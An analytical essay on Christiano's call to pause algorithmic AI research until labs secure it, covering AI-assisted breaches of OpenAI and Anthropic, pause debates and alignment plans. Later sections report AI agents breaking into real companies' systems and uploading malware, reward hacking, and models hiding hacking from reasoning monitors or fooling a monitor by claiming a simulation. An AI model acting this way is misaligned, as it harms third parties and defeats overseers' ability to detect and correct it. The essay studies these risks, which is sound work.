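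A thief who steals a model's weights gets one model that is ready to run, but it loses value as better models appear. Stolen methods take longer to use because the thief has to train a model with them, but they can improve every model the thief trains from then on. They also save the thief from testing methods that don't work, which makes up much of the cost of research.

### The break-in at OpenAI

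Christiano says theft would be easy, citing recent break-ins at both OpenAI and Anthropic by "extremely unsophisticated actors." According to Constantin, Christiano said the intruders reached Slack, a workplace messaging service, or OpenAI's shared code, and had enough access to extract most of the algorithmic work.

Patel brought up the OpenAI case in the interview. The intruders were three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, who reported what they found. Hacktron, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), says the researchers took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees on 25 July 2026. Those accounts gave them access to OpenAI's internal code and might have let them reach Slack and email. CBS News reports in *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* that they used Anthropic's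 Claude and needed "less than 72 hours".

The code the researchers reached contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to Wall Street Journal sources quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). Deutscher dates the break-in to June, but Hacktron's own date is more likely to be right. *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* ("Three people plus Claude break into OpenAI's core code"), a Chinese account of the Journal's report by 张, adds that these secrets help make models faster and more efficient, but that the code did not include model weights.

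OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of Hacktron's report and paid the researchers $6,500 through its bug bounty program. According to 张, OpenAI said its review found only "limited" reading of private code changes and of information about its repositories. The researchers say they avoided learning anything sensitive. To prove they had access, they proposed a harmless change to a document stored with the code, but OpenAI didn't accept the change.

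OpenAI described what the three researchers read and Christiano described what they could have taken, so both could be right. Christiano's point matters more for theft, because a spy would have gone further than the researchers did. Christiano's "most" is still a judgment, since nobody tested how much the researchers could have copied before OpenAI noticed.

Hacktron's technology chief, Mohan Pedhapati, told the press that the team was three ordinary people with subscriptions to AI tools. This was a little modest, since they were professionals, and 张 reports that they used a version of Claude open only to qualified security specialists. But the security company ThreatDown has found criminals selling access to similar accounts for as little as $800.

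Their first attempt, with an older Claude model, failed. Anthropic released a stronger model that evening, and the next day the attack worked. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of Abundant Security, said that software everywhere is full of flaws, and that until last year only a few thousand people had the skill to find them. AI agents are now giving that skill to people with much less training. Rapid progress therefore makes AI companies easier to rob and their work more valuable to thieves.

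### The break-in at Anthropic

The Anthropic incident that best fits Christiano's description became public on 26 October. Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by four former staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under a program in which Anthropic lets outside researchers look for security flaws. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

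Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the agents never got to its source code, model weights or customers' conversations. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off access the same day. It had found no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

The two companies also disagree about how serious the incident was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and didn't disclose all its testing. According to Tangermann, Anthropic also says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and attacking business software made by others. Cathedral's 12 hours may therefore cover only the part of the attack that succeeded. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible.

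Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest of the recent hacks because both OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work through Slack. Messages between researchers can reveal which experiments worked and what the company plans to try next. But if Anthropic is right about its source code, the incident is weaker evidence than the one at OpenAI, and it doesn't show that an intruder could have taken most of Anthropic's algorithmic work.

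"Extremely unsophisticated" is also a harsh description of Cathedral, which has raised $160 million and works for at least three federal agencies. But both groups of intruders were tiny compared with a national intelligence service. An unnamed Trump administration official called Cathedral's staff "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" and feared that China could soon do the same. Chowdhary notes that, according to Anthropic, Chinese state hackers had already used its coding tool to attack about 30 organizations in 2025.

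Mowshowitz points out that people who meant no harm carried out most of the important recent hacks, so those hacks caused no major damage. They are also the hacks the public is most likely to hear about. Spies don't announce their successes, so the lack of a publicly known theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

### How much security is enough?

Patel's transcript links Christiano's remark about weak security to a brief from RAND, an American policy research organization. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the strongest attackers a company could probably stop.

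| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
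| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An attempt by China to steal a superintelligence would be at level 5, since few operations could matter more to a government. Hacktron's attack would be near the bottom of the scale, since it took three people less than three days, and an amateur at level 1 could afford the $800 for a suitable account.

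That comparison suggests that in July, OpenAI's protection of its research ideas was much too weak to stop a state. It doesn't give OpenAI a level on RAND's scale, because the scale is for weights and Hacktron didn't reach any weights. Anthropic has published a target for its own weights that is roughly RAND's level 3. When it tightened their protection in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminals and other private attackers, but not states that singled it out.

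RAND's budgets also date from before AI agents could do much of a hacker's work. If $1,000 now buys an attack that used to take a team several months, a company has to keep improving its defenses just to stay at the same level.

Christiano said repairing security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. The companies took less than a day to close the holes that Hacktron and Cathedral reported, but it takes much longer to find unreported flaws and to change how thousands of employees share their work. 张 reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defense after the Hacktron and Hugging Face incidents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said a security review had found several serious problems, which the company had fixed.

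Six to 12 months seems plausible for stopping small groups and criminal gangs. It looks optimistic for level 5, since a company would have to withstand thousands of years' worth of skilled work by people who may also recruit its employees. Even six months would be half of the year in which Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive, which is why he wants companies to pause their work on algorithms first.

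### Security against the AI itself

Weak security would also help AI agents copy themselves to outside computers, which is how the takeover Christiano described begins. Some defenses, such as limits on outgoing traffic, would hinder both these agents and humans trying to steal a model.

Google disclosed a failure of this kind in September. According to Slashdot, Google's Gemini agents broke into three outside companies during a security test run by Irregular, an Israeli startup. A bug in the test gave the agents access to the open internet, which they were never supposed to have. They stopped when they identified the systems as real. Google concluded that Gemini had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise and that this wasn't misalignment. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organization Nightingale Collective, thought Google had concluded this too quickly.

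The people running the test failed to keep the agents inside it, whatever the agents' motives were. A more capable AI that wanted to leave might not stop when it noticed the mistake.

### Could China use what it stole?

A rival that stole a model would still need enough advanced AI chips to run many copies of it or test many new ideas. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China.

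Greenblatt's formula for software progress, labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45, gives a rough estimate of how fast the rival could go. Suppose AIs do all the research and the rival has a fifth as many chips as the American company. The rival can then run only a fifth as many AI researchers and experiments, so its research goes at 0.2^0.55 × 0.2^0.45 = 0.2, or a fifth of the company's full speed.

Suppose the company stops when it is one month of full-speed work away from an AI it couldn't control. A rival that has stolen its latest model and has a fifth as many chips would need five months to do that work. The company could use those five months, and its own chips, for work on safety. If the rival had half as many chips, it would need only two months. Either way, the company could slow down for a while, so Christiano's argument is too strong if it means that theft would make any slowdown impossible.

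But the rival's progress might speed up as its models improved, and it could move chips from serving customers to research. Stolen methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, a rival with a tenth of the chips can use it to train a model as good as the company's previous one. Algorithmic secrets are therefore especially valuable to China, and their theft would partly offset the export controls.

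A rival also needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train it. A chip shortage might keep China from winning a race to superintelligence, but China could probably still use a stolen model for something dangerous, such as hacking.

### What leaks without a break-in

Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anyone who can use the stronger model can try this, although companies forbid it and block accounts they catch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done it. Mowshowitz's newsletter of 29 October 2026 lists "massive fraudulent distillation" among the week's news. It also lists a flaw that OpenAI had fixed in the service that connects other companies' programs to its models.

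It is hard to measure how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Chinese companies also do good research, and a model can sound like ChatGPT simply because the internet is full of ChatGPT's answers. But if distillation already lets rivals nearly match each American model soon after its release, stealing the weights of a released model would gain them less than the nine-month example suggests.

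Rivals can't distill a model that the public has no access to. In an intelligence explosion, a company might use its best models for research for months before releasing them, if it released them at all. Meanwhile, rivals could distill only its older models. If the company became worried and stopped releasing new models, rivals would have nothing new to distill, but a thief inside its systems could still copy the strongest one.

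## Should AI companies pause algorithmic research now?

Christiano thinks AI companies should stop improving their methods for pre-training and reinforcement learning until they can protect the results. "I think they should stop that right now," he told Patel. Constantin reports that Christiano admitted few people share this view. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he didn't say what anyone at either company thinks of the idea.

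Many people in the industry share Christiano's worry, though not necessarily his remedy. He wrote in his September statement that many researchers and leaders had expressed concern that rapid recursive self-improvement is not consistent with safe development. He singled out a post on the subject by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Patel and Mowshowitz give different conditions for ending the pause. Patel writes that it would last until the companies can secure their weights and research secrets. Mowshowitz adds that alignment must be ready too. Christiano thinks the security repairs could take six to 12 months, but nobody knows how long alignment will take, so a pause on Mowshowitz's terms could last for years. Patel's version fits Christiano's quoted words better, because they are about methods that spread easily and that thieves could quickly steal.

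### What would stop and what would continue

The pause would stop experiments to find better ways to train models. Companies could still sell the models they have, buy chips, repair their security and study how their models behave. Häggström says the pause would cover only "certain kinds of algorithmic progress".

It is less clear whether a pause would let a company train a bigger model with its existing methods. Christiano didn't rule this out when he spoke to Patel, but in Toronto he had said that slowing down meant "not training GPT-7". A bigger model would still be worth stealing, although the thief would get no new ideas for building the next one.

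Cotra's illustration of the recent speed-up roughly shows how much the pause would slow progress. In it, computing power contributes one unit of progress a year and algorithms contribute three. Without algorithmic progress, the total would fall to a quarter of its current pace, or half its pace before the speed-up. The pause would also interrupt the feedback loop, because AIs could no longer use their research to produce better AI researchers. Companies would have to wait for more chips instead.

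It would be hard to decide which research to stop, because some work improves both safety and capabilities. RLHF, Christiano's best-known work, came out of alignment research and also made chatbots commercially useful. A grader that catches more cheating makes a model safer, but it also makes reinforcement learning work better. A company that stopped all such work would lose some of its most useful safety research, but exempting safety research would give its staff a strong reason to describe whatever they were doing as safety.

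Outsiders would also struggle to check that a company had stopped algorithmic research. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but a researcher can test an idea in a small experiment that looks like any other job. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, prefers limiting how much computing power companies use for AI research. Inspectors could probably measure that more easily than judge the purpose of each experiment.

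### Why pause before the danger is obvious?

Christiano expects companies will have to slow down at some point anyway. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying there is "very little chance" that the transition to superintelligence will look smooth. On that view, the choice is when to slow down, and Christiano fears that theft would make slowing down much harder later.

To illustrate what an early pause could gain, suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI is six months of full-speed research away and that fixing a company's security also takes six months. If the company keeps going, it reaches the dangerous level just as the fixes are finished. A thief who copies its work at the last moment gets there at the same time, so the company has no lead to use for safety work.

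Now suppose the company pauses for six months and then resumes behind good security. It reaches the dangerous level after 12 months, and a thief can take only what it had before the pause. Even a thief who copied everything on the first day has had only 12 months to build on it. If the thief has few chips and works at a fifth of the company's speed, they have done what the company could do in 2.4 months. The remaining 3.6 months' worth of work will take the thief another year and a half, which gives the company time to stop and be careful.

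A thief working at half the company's speed also reaches the dangerous level after 12 months. Any faster thief gets there first, so the company loses its lead by pausing. The case for pausing early is therefore much stronger if export controls keep China short of chips, or if China pauses too.

### Why some people would wait

A pause might achieve more once AIs can do much of the safety research. Suppose a company can stop for only three months, and AIs will eventually make its safety researchers five times as productive. Pausing at that point would produce as much safety research as 15 months would today. Waiting is better only if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the company will still be able and willing to stop then.

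Christiano gives reasons for doubt. Someone may have stolen the company's lead, and its managers may not notice the danger in time. The AIs that can do useful safety research may also be ones that nobody can yet trust, which would make their help less valuable than a simple calculation would indicate.

Another reason to wait is that most people don't yet see the danger. Patel subtitled the conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause without public support might not last, since investors and customers would press the companies to resume. If the companies gave in after a few months and nothing had gone wrong, it could be harder to persuade them to stop again.

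According to Patel's chapter list for the same conversation, Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. He gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, and at those odds a pause this winter would probably come years before the danger. This objection isn't decisive against Christiano's version, because companies have to repair their security no matter when the danger comes, and even a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion would justify considerable expense.

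Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, also opposes stopping now. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. He thinks companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their models more closely and delaying when something looks dangerous, but only if they are well ahead of their competitors. If the leaders paused now, he argues, their competitors would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, a company that has built practice tasks for training AI, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

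Decker is right that a company with a comfortable lead has room to be more careful. But he assumes the company will still have its lead when it needs it, which Christiano doubts. Decker would need to show either that theft is unlikely or that a thief couldn't do much with what they stole.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks people worry too much about stopping AI by mistake. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little. Grace also sees little risk that society would stop AI and never restart it. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She also doesn't think involving the public is very dangerous.

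Grace's comparison works well for a pause of a few months, but delay also does harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay could lead to millions of deaths. Christiano's proposal would delay some of those cures, but scientists could keep using existing models.

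### Should a company stop alone?

Much of the recent argument about pausing concerns what a company should do if its rivals won't stop. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, criticized one answer, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), in his essay *Against SURA*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition of SURA in full in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

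According to Alexander, supporters of SURA believe that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects everyone else to keep racing. They think its employees should quit, including those who work on safety. They also think a country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress at home, whatever other countries do. Alexander complains that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues without them.

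He wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He calls everything else Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes how Plan C would work in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The companies that care most about alignment would race to build the largest lead they can. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they would pause together and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They would release it at the last possible moment before their less careful rivals catch up.

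Alexander objects to SURA because nobody would be left to carry out Plan C if the careful companies stopped and their most safety-minded employees left. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks a large share of the futures that go well depend on that plan.

Vitalik Buterin replies that Plan C amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race for AI. In both cases, people who believe they are the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad guys. He judges a strategy partly by what would happen if everyone adopted it. If every company that considers itself responsible speeds up to stay ahead of the others, together they will produce the race they all fear.

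Alexander answered that he does favor bargaining. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. Alexander accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that it is wise to prepare for a global pause to fail. But he thinks reasonable calls for companies to stop would probably help even then. This seems right for a temporary halt that leaves a company's safety staff in place, but much more doubtful if everyone who cares about safety resigns.

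Christiano's proposal is far less drastic than SURA. Nobody would have to quit, and the companies would stay in business and resume their research once it was secure. Alexander would probably accept the proposal if OpenAI and Anthropic both took part, since that would be close to his second choice. He would probably reject it if only one company took part. Even with both, he might object to the timing, because Plan C saves the pause for the last moment before superintelligence.

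### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who once worked with Christiano at OpenAI, thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which one company pauses first but resumes training if the others don't follow. The company would move its researchers to alignment and product work instead of firing them. It might stop only its largest training runs, or also small-scale research into more capable models.

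Irving's plan is easier to carry out than a negotiated pause because a company acting alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. The company doesn't have to agree with others on a definition of forbidden research that suits all of them. It can then invite other companies and governments to help improve its definition.

Irving also disagrees with Alexander about which promises companies are likely to keep. A company might be more willing to promise "we will pause if the others do" than to pause, but it would later have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really paused. Irving says companies don't tend to act on such evidence. A company could leave the promise in place for years without ever deciding that the condition had been met.

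Irving's argument is stronger, but his plan has a similar problem later, when the company has to decide whether the others have followed. It will be losing money and customers in the meantime, so its managers will be tempted to conclude that the others haven't.

Irving would probably accept Christiano's pause as one form of his own, as long as it covered research. They would disagree if other companies refused to join. Irving would then let the company resume, but its security might still be weak, and Christiano's reason for stopping would still apply.

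### What the companies have done so far

In the summer of 2026, about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking for help to slow down if they need to. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the full text in *Import AI 467*. The signatories wrote that AI might improve faster than people can understand or control it, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Chief scientists and co-founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, as did the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

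They wanted the option of a pause, though they did not ask for one. Christiano fears that weak security will take that option away. The statement suggests that his position is less isolated than he told Patel, at least on the need to prepare.

Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that democratic governments and industry control the pace together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably.

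Since then, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House has recommended similar steps for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes both measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but neither one makes a company slow down.

Amodei published this second essay on 30 November, two weeks after the Christiano interview. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and lets the government slow development.

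Christiano's most specific proposal is that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after building a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. This would slow the feedback loop directly, because each generation of AI would start work on the next one later. It would do much less to prevent theft, because researchers could keep finding new training methods with the help of older models, and thieves could keep stealing those methods.

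Anthropic has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. According to a reader's comment on the post, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

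Amodei therefore agrees with Christiano that a company should sometimes improve its security before taking the next step. But Amodei has delayed a training run while letting research continue, whereas Christiano wants above all to stop the research.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time Amodei's measures would gain. Each of his estimates is the middle of a wide range.

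| Measure | Delay before AIs fully automate AI research | Delay before AIs can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic will try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is so small largely because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay. By January, they may have better methods than they would have used in November, which may let them make up most of the lost time. If Lifland's estimate is even roughly right, a company that wants to slow the feedback loop has to slow its research, as Christiano proposes.

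Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Those figures are awkward for Christiano because a company that stopped alone for six months could fall behind its American rivals. If all the American companies stopped for 12 months, they could lose their whole lead over China, unless a shortage of chips held China back.

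Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and supports three bills Amodei recommends to do this, including one on chip security. He adds that OpenAI also wants to pace development. He and Amodei both want federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and want companies to remain liable for harm they cause.

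Karpf doubts that AI companies should set their own pace. Writing about Amodei's first essay, he noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A company in first place has an interest in rules that keep everyone where they are. Christiano's proposal has a related weakness, because it lets companies decide when their security is good enough to resume. An outside body such as the government's testing institute would be a more credible judge.

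### Would an international agreement be necessary?

Lifland would accept Christiano's pause but go much further. He wants to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. He then wants American officials to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down.

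Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Any American lead is much shorter than that. If he is right, six to 12 months of better security would put the companies in a safer position but leave most of the problem unsolved.

Christiano also wrote in September that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take international coordination, so the two sides disagree less about the goal than their proposals suggest. Christiano's pause could begin without a treaty. It would also make a treaty easier to keep, because a government that agrees to stop at a certain level of AI wants to know that nobody can steal a more advanced model from one of its own companies.

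The two aims can also conflict. An American company that pauses because it fears Chinese spies is treating China as an enemy, while a treaty needs some trust. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about how soon superintelligence will come, agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty is necessary. Good security need not antagonize China, since it also protects a company against criminals, rival companies and its own AIs.

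### Should Christiano be on OpenAI's board?

Wilkins complains that Christiano's position at OpenAI undermines his warning. He compares Christiano to Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2* who learns that his work will destroy humanity, and imagines Dyson deciding to keep going to the office. Wilkins asks why researchers aren't "ripping the wires out of the walls" if they really believe their company's products could wipe out humanity.

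Mowshowitz quotes Alexander as saying that supporters of SURA hold a related view, that employees who take alignment seriously should quit, whatever their role. Christiano joined because he thought he could help OpenAI reduce the risk by serving on its Safety and Security Committee.

The comparison with Dyson is unfair, because Dyson was building the dangerous machine, while Christiano's job is to oversee the people building it. The company may progress a little more slowly if an engineer who trains models resigns, but if a member of the safety committee resigns, it loses a critic and may not slow down. The engineer therefore has a stronger case for quitting than Christiano does, although a resignation from the board would draw a lot of attention. Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that people who quit while raising the alarm get results.

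Wilkins's complaint also has little bearing on whether the warning is true. Christiano is asking OpenAI to give up research that could make it a lot of money, which someone promoting the company would be unlikely to do.

A better objection to the board seat is that a respected critic can make a company look more responsible than it is, even if he says he isn't endorsing it. Outsiders can't see what Christiano says in committee meetings or whether anyone listens. He judges AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify, and the same test applies to his decision to join. If OpenAI keeps improving its training methods at full speed while its security remains as weak as it is now, the seat will have given him little influence over the danger that worries him most.

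## What is the plan for keeping superintelligence under human control?

Christiano and Patel spent the last 11 minutes of the interview on how to align a superintelligence, in a chapter Patel titled "The best plan we have is to build the plane as we fly it". According to Patel's summary, fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help with the next few generations of models. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping people in control of a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

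Häggström describes the plan more bleakly, writing that the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to one is to hope that more capable AIs will solve the alignment problem for them. He reports Christiano as saying that things will probably end badly if the AIs don't come up with something clever that people haven't thought of yet.

The odds in Patel's summary apply to existing methods. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how likely AIs are to discover a better method in time, and neither account gives a probability for that.

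### How a grader can teach a model to bluff

Suppose a company is training a model to answer medical questions and wants it to admit when it doesn't know. A program grades the model against an answer key, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a 20% chance of guessing right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none. Training therefore strengthens confident guessing. This is reward hacking, because the model raises its score by misleading the people it is supposed to inform.

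The company can fix the grader by taking away a point for each wrong answer. A guess would then earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so training would favor the honest admission.

But this fix requires an answer key, and the company has none when it moves on to questions that no doctor has answered. A doctor or another AI then has to judge whether each answer looks right. If the judge accepts half of the wrong answers because they are well argued, wrong answers gain a point as often as they lose one, so guessing again raises the AI's score on average.

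| Grader | Average score for a guess | Score for "I don't know" | What training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, no penalty for errors | 0.2 | 0 | Guessing |
| Answer key, one point off for errors | −0.6 | 0 | Honesty |
| Judge who misses half the errors, one point off for the rest | 0.2 | 0 | Guessing |

A penalty of three points would make honesty score higher again, but only while the judge missed less than about 70% of the errors. It would also discourage useful answers, because even with a perfect answer key, the model would score best by staying silent unless it was more than 75% sure. Training would strengthen whatever style of wrong answer the judge missed, so the judge would miss more errors over time.

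Grading gets harder whenever a model's answers depend on knowledge its grader lacks. A company can keep improving the grader as long as experts can recognize a good answer, but there may be no experts who can judge a superintelligence's work.

### How well repairs work today

Repairs seem to be helping. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

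Anthropic found a similar improvement after several Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. A configuration error had given the models internet access they weren't supposed to have. Anthropic later recreated parts of these incidents to compare its models. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes to its training tasks probably caused the improvement.

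Even 30% is a high rate for severe harm, though it is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misbehavior this serious, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. This fits Christiano's view that such repairs will help for a few generations but can't be relied on after that.

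### A penalty that hid the problem

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it for signs of cheating. Penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions a plan to cheat might seem sensible, and Google did something similar by accident.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

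Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's full safety report. The 61% refers to how often the model used words connected with hacking. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. As a rough calculation, for every 100 hacks at the start of training, about 11 of them silent, there were 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacking had roughly quadrupled, but someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

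Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the model's thoughts. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although the run was small and Google didn't use it for any product.

Google responds by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. That removes the direct pressure to hide a plan, but it may not keep the reasoning honest. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that reward can favor self-serving reasoning even when nobody grades the reasoning. If a model's reasoning concludes that a safety rule doesn't apply, the model will take the forbidden action, and if the monitor misses it, training strengthens the reasoning that led to it. Baum thinks better monitors help but leave this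 incentive in place, so more training can make a model better at evading them.

The Mythos 5 incident shows how such reasoning can defeat a monitor. The model uploaded malicious software to a public site used by programmers, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the attack because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions directly, would have caught the attack.

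But Anthropic's investigation doesn't fully support Baum's explanation. Self-serving reasoning didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, and more alignment training reduced it on a test the company had kept separate. Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If it works on the largest models, companies could correct the pressure that produces a bad habit instead of penalizing its signs.

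### Do several uncertain approaches add up?

The overall odds can be better than even when "no single approach has better than even odds." Suppose, as an illustration, that researchers have three approaches, each with a 40% chance of working. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one works is about 78%. If they all succeed or fail together, that chance is only 40%.

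The truth is probably between these extremes, since many approaches share assumptions. Suppose all three work only if people can recognize when a model is deceiving them, and there is a 50% chance they can. If they can, each approach has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others. Each approach still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 50%. Adding a fourth or fifth approach with the same requirement would raise that chance by almost nothing.

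A company also has to know which approach has worked. If it can use only one and can't tell which works, its chance of success is still only 40%, even if the approaches are fully independent. Using several together would help, as long as they don't interfere with one another. Finding a method that doesn't depend on human judgment, or a better way to test the existing ones, is therefore more useful than adding another similar approach.

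### What AI alignment researchers have achieved

In 2023, OpenAI was already planning to hand alignment research to AIs by building an automated researcher about as good as a human one. In *24*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, Filan (2023) interviewed Jan Leike, the project's co-lead, about the plan and its four-year deadline. That deadline falls in mid-2027, within the year in which Christiano gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving.

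AIs can already do parts of the job. Petri, a tool from 2025, automatically puts models through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that repairs such failures. The agent reduced flattery and political bias in other models with little human help.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, took on a problem closer to controlling a superintelligence. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a much weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stood in for people, and the strong one for an AI that knows more than they do. Anthropic measured success as the share of the gap between them that the training recovered:

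(trained student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's best possible result − teacher's result)

A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

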